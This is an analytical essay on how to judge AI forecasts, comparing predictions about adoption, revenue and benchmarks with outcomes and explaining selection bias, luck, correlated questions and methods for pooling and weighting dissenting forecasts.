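The essay's main claim is hard to score so soon because "over decades" does not specify a result that would refute it in 2026. Most people who expected rapid progress in AI did not expect a transformed economy by now either. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, AI has no visible effect on world economic growth in 2026. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and reports that there have been none. Narayanan and Kapoor have been right so far, but their view on this question differed little from that of most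 forecasters.

Dario Amodei's May 2025 forecast would help distinguish between the two sides. He said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Because he said "could", he would not strictly be wrong if this didn't happen. But if it happened by 2030, it would be very hard to reconcile with slow diffusion.

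### Work and white-collar hiring

The share of work people do with AI's help is a more direct measure of adoption. Most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected it to reach 4% by the end of 2025, but according to Todd it was 5.7%, so their forecasts were again too low, by a factor of about 1.4. Even at 5.7%, people were doing the great majority of work without AI three years after ChatGPT came out.

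A rough calculation shows why such a share has little visible effect on the economy. If AI helps with a share *s* of working hours and makes people *k* times as fast during them, then

increase in total output ≈ s × (k − 1)

If people use AI for 5.7% of their work hours and it makes them 1.25 times as fast in those hours, the figure Anthropic's employees gave for their own coding in 2025, output rises by about 1.4%. Spread over three years, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which economists could easily miss among the other things that affect growth. If AI had made people twice as fast in those hours, output would have risen by 5.7%, which would be easier to see.

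The next few years should be more informative. Todd forecasts that AI will assist with 12% of work by 2027, so the share would have to double in about two years. The panel's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours by 2030, which requires growth of about 26% a year from the 2025 level. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept either figure, since AI can assist with work without transforming it.

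White-collar hiring shows signs of trouble, although the overall job figures look normal. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported by Axios in November 2026, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, so someone looking only for mass layoffs would have missed it.

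The study names AI as a possible cause, but ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023, and very few employers could have reorganised work around it by then. Higher interest rates and a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic could plausibly explain the early part of the fall. AI may account for more of the recent part, since managers can stop recruiting because they expect AI to do the work, before it does. Forecasters who expected AI to affect white-collar jobs by now have some evidence for their view, but not enough to count the forecast as correct.

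### Revenue grew faster than almost anyone forecast

Revenue also measures use, because customers have to decide that AI is worth paying for. Most revenue forecasts have been too low, which is the opposite of what one would expect if sceptics were right about adoption in general. The figures below are annualised, usually by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
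|---|---|---|
| AI Digest median: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Cotra: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2026 | $110 billion | $100 billion by July without xAI |
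| Todd: leading companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Open |

Even the AI Digest's bullish respondents expected only about half of the actual revenue. Epoch AI found a partial explanation. The survey gave the companies' latest revenue as $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but tripling from the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

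Some people may also have forecast total revenue for 2025, which would be lower than the annualised rate at the end of the year, but this probably explains little. Of the 33 people who gave reasons, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

The AI Futures Project found that *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast for the end of 2025 was only slightly too low. Nine months later, Anthropic was earning about 1.7 times what the scenario had predicted for its leading company, although most other events have happened more slowly than it predicted.

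Epoch AI quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the rate sceptics do, and thought the survey largely supported him, except on revenue.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own mechanism may explain the exception. A programmer can start paying for a coding assistant in minutes and can usually test whether the code works, whereas a driverless taxi company needs vehicles, permits and years of safety data. Forecasters who expected AI in general to progress as slowly as self-driving cars would therefore have been badly wrong about software.

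Revenue can also grow quickly without AI spreading very far, because existing customers may spend more, especially if they run many agents at once. And $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of that money comes from other countries. Very fast revenue growth is therefore compatible with the lack of any large effect on output so far, but it counts against the prediction that businesses would soon find AI useless and stop paying for it.

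Todd's forecast is the only one in the table that may prove too high, a possibility he acknowledges. Revenue would have to grow 2.25-fold between July and the end of December to reach his $225 billion. That is conceivable, since the leading companies' revenue roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and July. Even if revenue falls short, Todd may still beat the superforecasters, who predicted $90 billion. The two forecasts cover slightly different groups of companies, but his will be closer by ratio if the total ends the year above about $142 billion.

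## How selection and luck distort the record

Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Jessica Taylor's collection of predictions about 2025 suggests the opposite, since only one of the 12 she graded fully came true and most of the misses overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that records "the loudest public predictions about AI", had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026, and one was correct. The graders all seem to have been honest, and their results differ mainly because they scored different people.

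### Who gets into the sample

Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample. She prefers specific predictions about the near future because she can grade them sooner, but this skews the sample towards people who expect something dramatic, since people who expect an uneventful year rarely announce it. *2023 in AI predictions*, from the same series, includes an 80% forecast that within a year most parties would consider the alignment problem (making AI do what people intend) largely solved or on its way to being solved.

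Suppose 1,000 people forecast a benchmark score. Their forecasts follow a bell curve centred on 35%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the actual score is 50%. Of all the forecasts, 77% would be too low. But if only forecasts above 60% attract attention, someone collecting forecasts would find about 106, all too high.

Something similar happened with the Millennium Prize problems. Taylor noticed a post in which McLau gave a 60% chance of a solution in 2025, and it counts as an overestimate in Taylor's collection because the proof came later. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave only a 10% chance by 2027, which looks like an underestimate now that OpenAI has solved Navier–Stokes.

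Selection can affect survey results too. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that respondents to the AI Digest survey could skip any question, so they could avoid the ones they found hard. But the survey's organisers did not choose people because they had made a particular bold forecast, and choosing that way is what makes a collection of striking predictions so misleading.

Forecasts with close deadlines settle first, and the most optimistic people set the closest deadlines, so the first results in a new collection come mostly from the boldest claims. Of the ledger's six open forecasts, three were "on track" in September. If those three come true before any others settle, its record will improve from one in five to four in eight. This order of settling works against optimists, but questions that can resolve yes early and no only at the deadline favour them.

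The State of AI Report avoids part of the problem by ending each annual edition with about ten predictions and grading all of them in the next. Its hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits, is much higher than the ledger's 20%. However, the report chooses and grades its own predictions.

### Choosing forecasts by what happened

After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show why singling out people who predicted a crisis is a poor way to find good forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a perfect forecaster would know and a larger random part that nobody could predict. They compared this perfect forecaster with one who always predicted the long-run average and an "extremist" who added a large constant to the perfect forecast.

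| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst of the three overall but the best on extreme outcomes, which are the ones people remember. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. If a shop's managers check sales forecasts only on days when the strawberries run out, a forecaster can impress them by predicting enormous demand every day.

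People compare forecasts of famous results in mathematics, such as the Olympiad gold medal and the Navier–Stokes proof, because AI achieved them. This makes the comparisons flawed evidence, since whoever gives an event the highest probability scores best if it happens, even if a lower probability was more sensible at the time. Cotra's ten tasks for 2026 are a fairer test because she chose them in advance, and AI still can't do some of them.

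Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what people forecast instead of by what happened. For AI, one could collect every case where someone gave a dramatic advance at least a 50% chance of happening within a year, then count how many of those advances happened. Lerch and colleagues also describe scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration.

### Lucky streaks

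If 1,000 people guess at random on five independent questions with even odds, about 31 of them (1,000 / 2⁵) will get all five right, and each could probably give a convincing explanation for their correct guesses.

Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 are skilled and answer each question correctly 80% of the time. On average, about seven of them will get all five right, along with about 31 of the 980 guessers. Someone with a perfect record therefore has only about an 18% chance of being skilled. After ten questions, about two skilled people and one guesser will still have perfect records, so the chance rises to roughly 69%.

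A better way to separate skill from luck is to pick the winners of one round and score them on the next. A group that was merely lucky would fall back to average. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites evidence that superforecasters pass this test on geopolitics. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a US government tournament, and they remained unusually accurate for several years. This is good evidence of skill at geopolitical forecasting, but they still did worse than the experts on AI benchmarks in 2022.

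### When a correct bold call is a bad sign

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can even be evidence of poor judgement. The argument is based on a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts published in *The Wall Street Journal*. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. Fang says in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals are more likely to do so.

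Suppose five of the next 100 quarters will bring an extreme result. A careful economist predicts an extreme result twice and is right once. A reckless one predicts one 40 times, roughly at random, and is right about twice. The reckless economist has about twice as many famous successes, but also about 38 false alarms.

The newspaper data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who correctly called the most unusual events (six) had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts. Sung Won Sohn, another forecaster, was one of the few to predict a jump in inflation. He credited his forecast to a visit to a maker of $250 jeans who couldn't keep up with demand. In the two previous periods, he had ranked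 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A reviewer on the finance website Daily Speculations criticised the study for its short, dated sample, which ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005. According to the reviewer, Denrell and Fang counted a result as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and found a correlation of 0.53 between success at calling extremes and average error. That correlation accounts for only about 28% of the variation in error. The reviewer also thought the method would produce some correlation by chance. People who often stray from the average should have both more extreme hits and more large errors. This is close to Denrell and Fang's own explanation, so it makes their finding less surprising but doesn't show that it is false.

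The result may not apply well to AI. Interest rates and inflation go up and down, so someone who always predicts a leap will soon be wrong. Surprises on AI benchmarks since 2020 have mostly been upward, so people who kept expecting more were rarely wrong. Denrell says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all, which is too strong for a field where the consensus was repeatedly too low. The study is a good reason not to trust someone for a single bold success, but it doesn't show that people who made bold forecasts about AI had poor judgement.

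### Why forecasters exaggerate

Some bold forecasts don't reflect what the forecaster believes. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled a market in which some clients follow forecasters' accuracy closely and others go to whoever did best last time. In their model, forecasters with identical information and beliefs still publish different predictions, because being the only one who was right attracts so many clients from the second group.

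An earlier version of the paper compared the model with 20 years of forecasts of US economic growth. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a wide margin. Laster and colleagues also found that, as their model predicted, forecasters moved further from the consensus in industries where their pay depended more on publicity.

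Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, describe the exaggeration more precisely. In their model, an honest forecaster combines private evidence with what everyone already expects:

honest forecast = w × private evidence + (1 − w) × common expectation

The weight *w* on a forecaster's private evidence depends on how reliable that evidence is. If everyone expects AGI in 2040 but a forecaster's equally reliable private evidence points to 2030, then *w* is 0.5 and the honest forecast is 2035. In a winner-take-all contest, forecasters use a higher *w*, because fewer rivals will be right if the outcome is unusual. With a *w* of 0.7, the same person would say 2033.

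Reputation can have the opposite effect. If the audience takes forecasts at face value, forecasters who want to seem well informed have an incentive to move towards the common expectation. But the data that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite fit the contest theory better, since high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low.

Commentators on AI compete for attention, which probably rewards exaggeration in both directions. A company leader may raise more money by promising AGI soon, and a sceptic may sell more subscriptions by predicting a crash. The New Yorker reports Tetlock's finding that pundits who give the most interesting interviews tend to get more press coverage, although being interesting correlates only weakly with accuracy. A panel that pays for accuracy reduces this incentive, which is another reason its forecasts are less extreme than the ones people remember.

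### How many independent questions?

The answers to most questions about AI capabilities since 2020 have depended heavily on a single fact, that progress was fast. Someone who expected this could be right about mathematics, coding and computer use without knowing much about any of them, so twenty correct answers are much weaker evidence of skill than they seem.

A standard formula shows how much weaker. Suppose a forecaster answers *n* questions, the score on each has variance *s*² (a measure of how much chance affects it), and any two scores have correlation *r*. The variance of the average score adds up the *n* individual variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs of different questions, each equal to *rs*², and divides the total by *n*²:

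variance of the average = (s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For *m* independent questions, the variance would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same amount of information:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 questions and a correlation *r* of 0.5, *m* is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. More questions of the same kind would hardly raise *m*, because it can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

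| Correlation between questions | Independent questions equivalent to 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 |

The difference matters a great deal for luck. Only about one guesser in a million would get 20 independent even-odds questions right, but one in four would get two right. (This comparison is loose, because the formula is about average scores, not perfect records.)

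The formula assumes that chance affects all questions equally, that every pair of questions is equally correlated, and that the final score is a simple average. But real questions come in clusters. Questions about two coding benchmarks may be almost the same, while a question about the number of radiologist jobs has little to do with either.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for AI forecasts, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath and OSWorld scores are quite correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. But the median forecast for 2025 was too high on one benchmark and too low on others, so the correlation between forecast errors must have been well below 1. It may have been higher in 2022, when forecasts from superforecasters and experts were too low on all three language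 benchmarks.

### Changing definitions and rewritten forecasts

Forecasters have also meant different things by AGI. Among the people in Taylor's collection, David Patterson defined it as AI that can do all jobs, and Andrew Critch as AI that can replace people at lower cost in most jobs, weighted by power. The programmer Victor Taelin defined it as an algorithm that can prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he can. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote and verified the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, probably meets Taelin's definition, but no AI meets Patterson's. Taylor thinks the term "AGI" is becoming less useful, so predictions need a concrete test.

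The meaning of "AI" has also changed. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, recalls an old saying that "machine learning" is whatever computers can already do and "artificial intelligence" is whatever they can't do yet. Under that usage AI could never arrive, but he thinks the distinction disappeared around 2022 and that people now use "AI" for everything from spam filters to systems that don't exist yet. He cites a journalist who tried to avoid AI for 48 hours and concluded that he couldn't check his email. Under this broader meaning, a forecast that nearly everyone would soon use AI came true long before ChatGPT.

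A record can misstate a forecast after the event even when the definitions don't change. AI Forecast Ledger credits Yudkowsky with a hit for the claim that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. He had only put the chance at 16% or more, and a forecast of 16% gets a poor Brier score of 0.71. The ledger's entry for Hinton distorts the forecast to his disadvantage. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, but the ledger graded him on whether it had displaced them. The ledger does date its changes, and its history shows that it withdrew the Hinton verdict in June 2026 and graded the forecast again a week later.

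Forecasters also revise their own claims, as Marcus did when he narrowed the meaning of his "wall" essay. Memory is unreliable even when nobody has a motive to distort it, so Cotra couldn't check her impression that she used to underestimate benchmarks.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would start with a full list of forecasters, made before anyone knew who would be right, and keep people on it even if they did badly or dropped out. Everyone would answer the same questions, with the wording, deadlines and grading rules fixed in advance. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest, because it keeps surveying the same groups. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a public survey that also records forecasts in advance, but people choose whether to take part and which questions to answer.

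The test would need many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison of AI and human forecasters for its limited statistical power, because it used only 30 questions. If 30 questions had a correlation of just 0.1 with one another, they would be worth fewer than eight independent ones. Questions about different subjects and years would help more than another set of benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the 2022 tournament's questions about 2030 to check whether accuracy over a few years predicts accuracy over a longer period.

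The hardest requirement to meet is a period of slow progress. Benchmark scores have risen quickly throughout the 2020s, so a correct forecast from those years doesn't show whether the forecaster recognised that progress would be fast or would have predicted fast progress in any decade. The founders of AI also confidently predicted fast progress, and they were wrong for decades. Driverless cars are a partial substitute, because they spread slowly in the same years that language models improved quickly. But few people seem to have given probabilities for both, so nobody can tell how many of those who were right about language models would have been wrong about cars.

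## How much weight to give an outlying forecast

Nobody has yet run a test that meets all of these conditions, but people who plan around AI still have to decide how much weight to give a forecaster who disagrees with the rest. Suppose nine people give an event a 5% chance and a tenth gives it 60%. *Pooling* rules, which combine several people's forecasts into one, differ a great deal in how much the tenth person's forecast changes the result.

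### Four ways to pool ten forecasts

The *median* is the middle forecast, or the average of the middle two. A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. The *arithmetic mean* averages all of them. The *geometric mean of odds* first turns each probability into odds, so 5% becomes 1/19 and 60% becomes 1.5. It then multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root:

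pooled odds = ((1/19)⁹ × 1.5)^(1/10) ≈ 0.074

Odds of 0.074 are a probability of about 6.9%. The table also shows what happens if the tenth person says 99% or 0.1% instead.

| Rule | Tenth person says 60% | 99% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.9% | 10.1% | 3.4% |
| Arithmetic mean | 10.5% | 14.4% | 4.5% |

The median would still be 5% if four of the ten people said 60%. That is useful when an extreme forecast is probably a mistake, perhaps because someone misread the question. But *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) points out that resistance to outliers helps only if the outliers are wrong. When the outlier is on the right side, the median does worse than the mean.

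The arithmetic mean suits cases where the forecasters rely on rival theories and at most one theory can be right. If each of the ten theories has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the probability of the event is exactly the arithmetic mean, 10.5%. The geometric mean makes more sense when people agree on how the world works but have seen different evidence. It also responds much more to a sceptic who is nearly certain. If the tenth person moves from 0.1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, while the geometric mean falls from 3.4% to 2.7%.

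That sensitivity is a problem if people say 0% carelessly, because a single 0% makes the geometric mean 0% whatever everyone else says. Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean on AI Impacts' survey because, in almost any year, many respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Extreme answers can be capped, but the result then depends largely on the choice of cap. He found that the arithmetic mean gave roughly the same answer as a geometric mean with forecasts below 10% raised to 10% and forecasts above 90% lowered to 90%.

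For most questions, the choice of rule matters less than these examples suggest. On about 850 settled Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds had an average Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the arithmetic mean 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered every rule's score to between 0.116 and 0.122, a bigger improvement than switching rules produced. An outlying forecast may be the only one updated since the latest news, so it's worth checking the dates before choosing a rule.

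### Extremizing

Averages also fail to combine separate pieces of evidence held by different forecasters. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies raising the probability to 70%. Someone who had both pieces should say about 84%, but every rule in the table gives 70%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal because it does not collect the information behind them. *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes a related result, that if people start from a shared belief, an arithmetic average generally cannot match what they would conclude from all their evidence together.

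The usual remedy is *extremizing*, which makes the pooled forecast more confident. For probabilities, one raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

Researchers who studied forecasts of international events found that a power of about 2.5 worked best for groups of expert forecasters. Applying that power to the ten forecasts cuts the geometric mean from 6.9% to about 0.15%, which removes nearly all of the dissenter's influence.

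This version of the formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which makes sense only if everyone started there. If they started from a base rate of 2% instead, even the nine cautious forecasters had found some reason to go higher, and pushing the pooled forecast away from 2% by the same power gives about 33%. The result depends almost entirely on the base rate, which, as Hanea and colleagues note, people seldom know. For something AI has never done before, they may not even agree on which cases to count when estimating one.

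Extremizing also goes wrong when forecasters share their evidence. If the two people at 70% had read the same article, 70% was already the right answer. Most people who forecast AI see the same benchmark results and company announcements, so their evidence overlaps. On the Metaculus questions, extremizing with a power of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score of the geometric mean but worsened its log score from −0.37 to −0.39, presumably because a few of the more confident forecasts were badly wrong.

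### Weights from past accuracy

If the dissenter has a better record than the others, giving everyone equal weight wastes information. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for setting the weights. Researchers have used it on subjects from nuclear safety to a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. The organisers already know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

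If an expert answers 20 such questions well, about one true value should fall below the expert's ranges and one above, with the other 18 split evenly around the medians. Cooke's method measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. It multiplies this measure by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product to set the expert's weight. If a dissenter earned half the total weight this way, the weighted average of the ten forecasts would be 32.5%.

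Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions in each study and scored them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two weightings were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen less than once in five million tries.

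The gain from performance weights depended mostly on whether the panel's best expert was well calibrated. When that expert was, performance weights scored about 2.1 times as high as equal weights, but otherwise only 1.2 times. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels did not reproduce the large differences between real experts, so those differences were not just luck.

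This is good evidence that skill carries over to similar questions in the same study, but weaker evidence that it carries over to questions that will take ten years to settle. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges that a true test on new outcomes is rarely possible. The method is also harder to use for yes-or-no events. According to Hanea and colleagues, measuring accuracy reliably takes many more questions when experts give probabilities than when they estimate quantities. Few AI forecasters have answered that many questions.

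### Weights from contributions to the crowd

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, weight forecasters by how much they improve the group's forecast rather than by their own accuracy. They measure a person's contribution as the crowd's average score on past questions with that person included, minus its average score without them. They then drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

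This can favour a minority because someone who agrees with the crowd changes its score very little. For the ten forecasts, including the dissenter improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.90 to 0.80 if the event happens, and worsens it only from 0.0025 to 0.011 if it doesn't. The dissenter's contribution is therefore positive if such events happen more than about 8% of the time, which is far below the dissenter's forecast of 60%.

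The formula can also give a dissenter too much weight. Suppose the same ten people keep giving these forecasts and the events happen 10% of the time. The dissenter then gets about 74% of the weight, and the pooled forecast rises to about 45%. Giving the dissenter a little weight would have made the crowd more accurate, but the formula gives far more than that. Real crowds are larger and more varied, so this is an extreme example.

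Budescu and Chen tested the method on volunteers' forecasts of 104 current events. Of the volunteers, 420 had answered at least ten questions. Keeping only the 220 positive contributors and weighting them reduced the crowd's Brier score from 0.163 to 0.117, a 28% improvement. About 60% of that improvement came from choosing whom to include, and the rest came from the unequal weights. Weighting people by their own past accuracy instead made the crowd less accurate than a simple average.

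The results on new questions were more mixed. Across 90 later events, the method improved the crowd's forecasts by 39%, but on the 16 economic questions it was about 10% worse than the simple average by the study's measure of improvement. In a second test, which used professional forecasts of European inflation and economic growth, the method helped with inflation. On growth, neither the crowd nor the weighted group beat a forecast that gave every range of outcomes the same probability, so the method had no skill to identify. Of the forecasters in both tests, 41% made a positive contribution on one subject but not the other, so a good record on AI benchmarks may not carry over to a subject such as employment.

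### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Both of those methods need a track record. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can work on a single question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The rule picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect to be outnumbered. So "no" gets more votes than people predicted on average, and the rule selects it. Confidence would not have revealed the answer, because both groups were about equally sure.

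The researchers tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest on state capitals, at 48%, and only 14% on general knowledge. The art questions show how a majority can be too cautious. An art professional shown a work worth $100,000 had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only about 10% of the time. In effect, the rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

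Someone already knew the answers to most of these questions. Predicting the future is harder, because the minority may not know anything the majority doesn't. Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* reports a test of the rule on a season of American football. Among participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, the rule predicted 170 of 256 games correctly, slightly fewer than the most common prediction among media experts. Before one game, 22% of participants backed the Cleveland Browns, more than the 20% that participants had predicted on average, so the rule picked the Browns, who lost.

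The same thing could easily happen with the ten AI forecasts. One of the ten people thinks the event is more likely than not, so if the group expected only 5% of people to think so, the rule would pick "yes" because of that single vote. The rule also depends on people knowing how unusual their views are, and many respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey apparently didn't. When dissenters overestimate how many people agree with them, their answer needs more votes for the rule to pick it.

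A related method produces a probability instead of a yes or no. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) ask people for their own probability and the average they expect from others. Each person's weight is proportional to the gap between the two. For example, if one of ten forecasters says 60% and expects the others to average 5%, the gap is 55 points. If the other nine each say 5% and expect an average of 7%, their gaps are two points each. The dissenter then gets about 75% of the weight, and the pooled forecast is about 46%.

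On 500 true-or-false statements from school science, an extremized version of this method improved the Brier score by 0.066 compared with simple averaging. But a large gap can reflect either private knowledge or an opinion that the forecaster knows is eccentric. On the school science statements, people who knew they disagreed with others were often right. That may not be true of forecasts for 2040, because nobody can look up the answers yet.

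### Are bold forecasters better in other fields?

Company earnings forecasts provide much better data on dissent than AI forecasts do, because analysts forecast the same earnings repeatedly and soon learn the results. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the herd. Bold forecasts were also more common among analysts who had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for larger brokerages, and less common among those who covered more industries.

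In this research, a forecast counts as bold if it differs from both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast. That definition probably explains much of the result, since an analyst who moves away from both has often learned something new. A commentator who has predicted the same crash or breakthrough for ten years would not count as bold.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Budescu and Chen cite research in which the weaker stock analysts made the bolder predictions. *Local versus foreign analysts forecast accuracy* (2021) cites several studies in which following the herd improved the quality of forecasts. Denrell and Fang found that the best predictor of extreme economic results was the worst forecaster overall, which also counts against trusting boldness by itself. These studies define boldness in different ways, so they don't directly contradict one another, but they give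 no general reason to raise or lower the weight of an outlier. A recent change of mind by someone with a good record is a better reason to give a forecast more weight than its distance from the consensus.

### How far four results should move the weights

Bayes' rule can turn a track record into weights. It takes the initial odds that one forecaster is a better guide than another and multiplies them, for each result, by the ratio of the first forecaster's probability for that result to the second's. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for four AI outcomes in its 2022 tournament can illustrate the calculation.

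| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results are independent, the ratios multiply to about 65, and someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups should give the experts about 98% of the weight. But the results all depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as one piece of evidence with a typical ratio of about 2.8 (the geometric mean of the four), the experts get 74%. If the correlation between questions is 0.5, the four results count as 1.6 independent ones under the formula for effective sample size, and the experts get about 84%.

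These figures are only an illustration. They compare group averages rather than individuals who stuck to one theory. For the three benchmarks, the update should use the probability of the exact score, but the published figures are probably the probabilities of a score at least that high. All four results were also upward surprises, which favour whichever group was more bullish.

The difference between giving experts a weight of 98% and a weight of 74% may matter less than it seems. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. The pooled forecast is 5% with equal weights, about 7% with a 74% weight on the experts, and about 9% with a 98% weight. It is also doubtful that the weights should apply to this question, since short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

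### Questions to ask about the outlier

Formulas can't account for the dissenter's reasons, which often matter more than the number. A useful way to judge the dissenter is to compare how often they say something like "60%" before events that happen and before events that don't. Suppose they do so before 30% of the events that happen and 3% of those that don't. The forecast is then ten times as likely if the event is coming, so someone who started at 5% should move to about 34%. If the dissenter says 60% about everything, the ratio is one and the estimate stays at 5%.

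Few people have a record long enough to estimate that ratio, so one has to look at the *mechanism*, the process that the dissenter thinks will produce the result. For example, a dissenter might argue that companies will use ten times as much computing power each year and that scores have risen steadily with computing power, and other people can check both claims. "Progress always surprises people" barely describes a mechanism. Hanea and colleagues report that when people judged whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science would replicate, those who gave a greater number of distinct reasons were more accurate on average. But a vivid reason can still be a poor one, like the visit to a jeans maker behind Sung Won Sohn's inflation forecast.

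The argument behind a forecast deserves more weight if it has already predicted other results before they were known. Gwern's argument about scale predicted much of what language models achieved after 2020. Dreyfus's account of what computers lacked worked well for about a decade, then failed when people extended it to all digital machines. If an argument has made no past predictions, one can ask what it implies for the next six months, as Greenblatt did with Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI.

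A forecaster's record should also count for more when the new question is similar to the ones already scored. Hinton's understanding of neural networks was a good reason to take his forecast about reading scans seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust his view of how many radiologists hospitals would need. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' advantage over superforecasters on AI benchmarks did not extend to climate technology. A record of forecasting mathematics benchmarks should therefore count for a lot on another mathematics benchmark, less on scientific discoveries, and very little on economic growth.

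### Preparing without believing

What one should believe depends on the evidence, while what one should do also depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that preparing for an event costs *C*, that the event would cause a loss *L* to someone unprepared, and that preparation would prevent a fraction *f* of that loss. Preparing is worthwhile on average if

p × f × L > C

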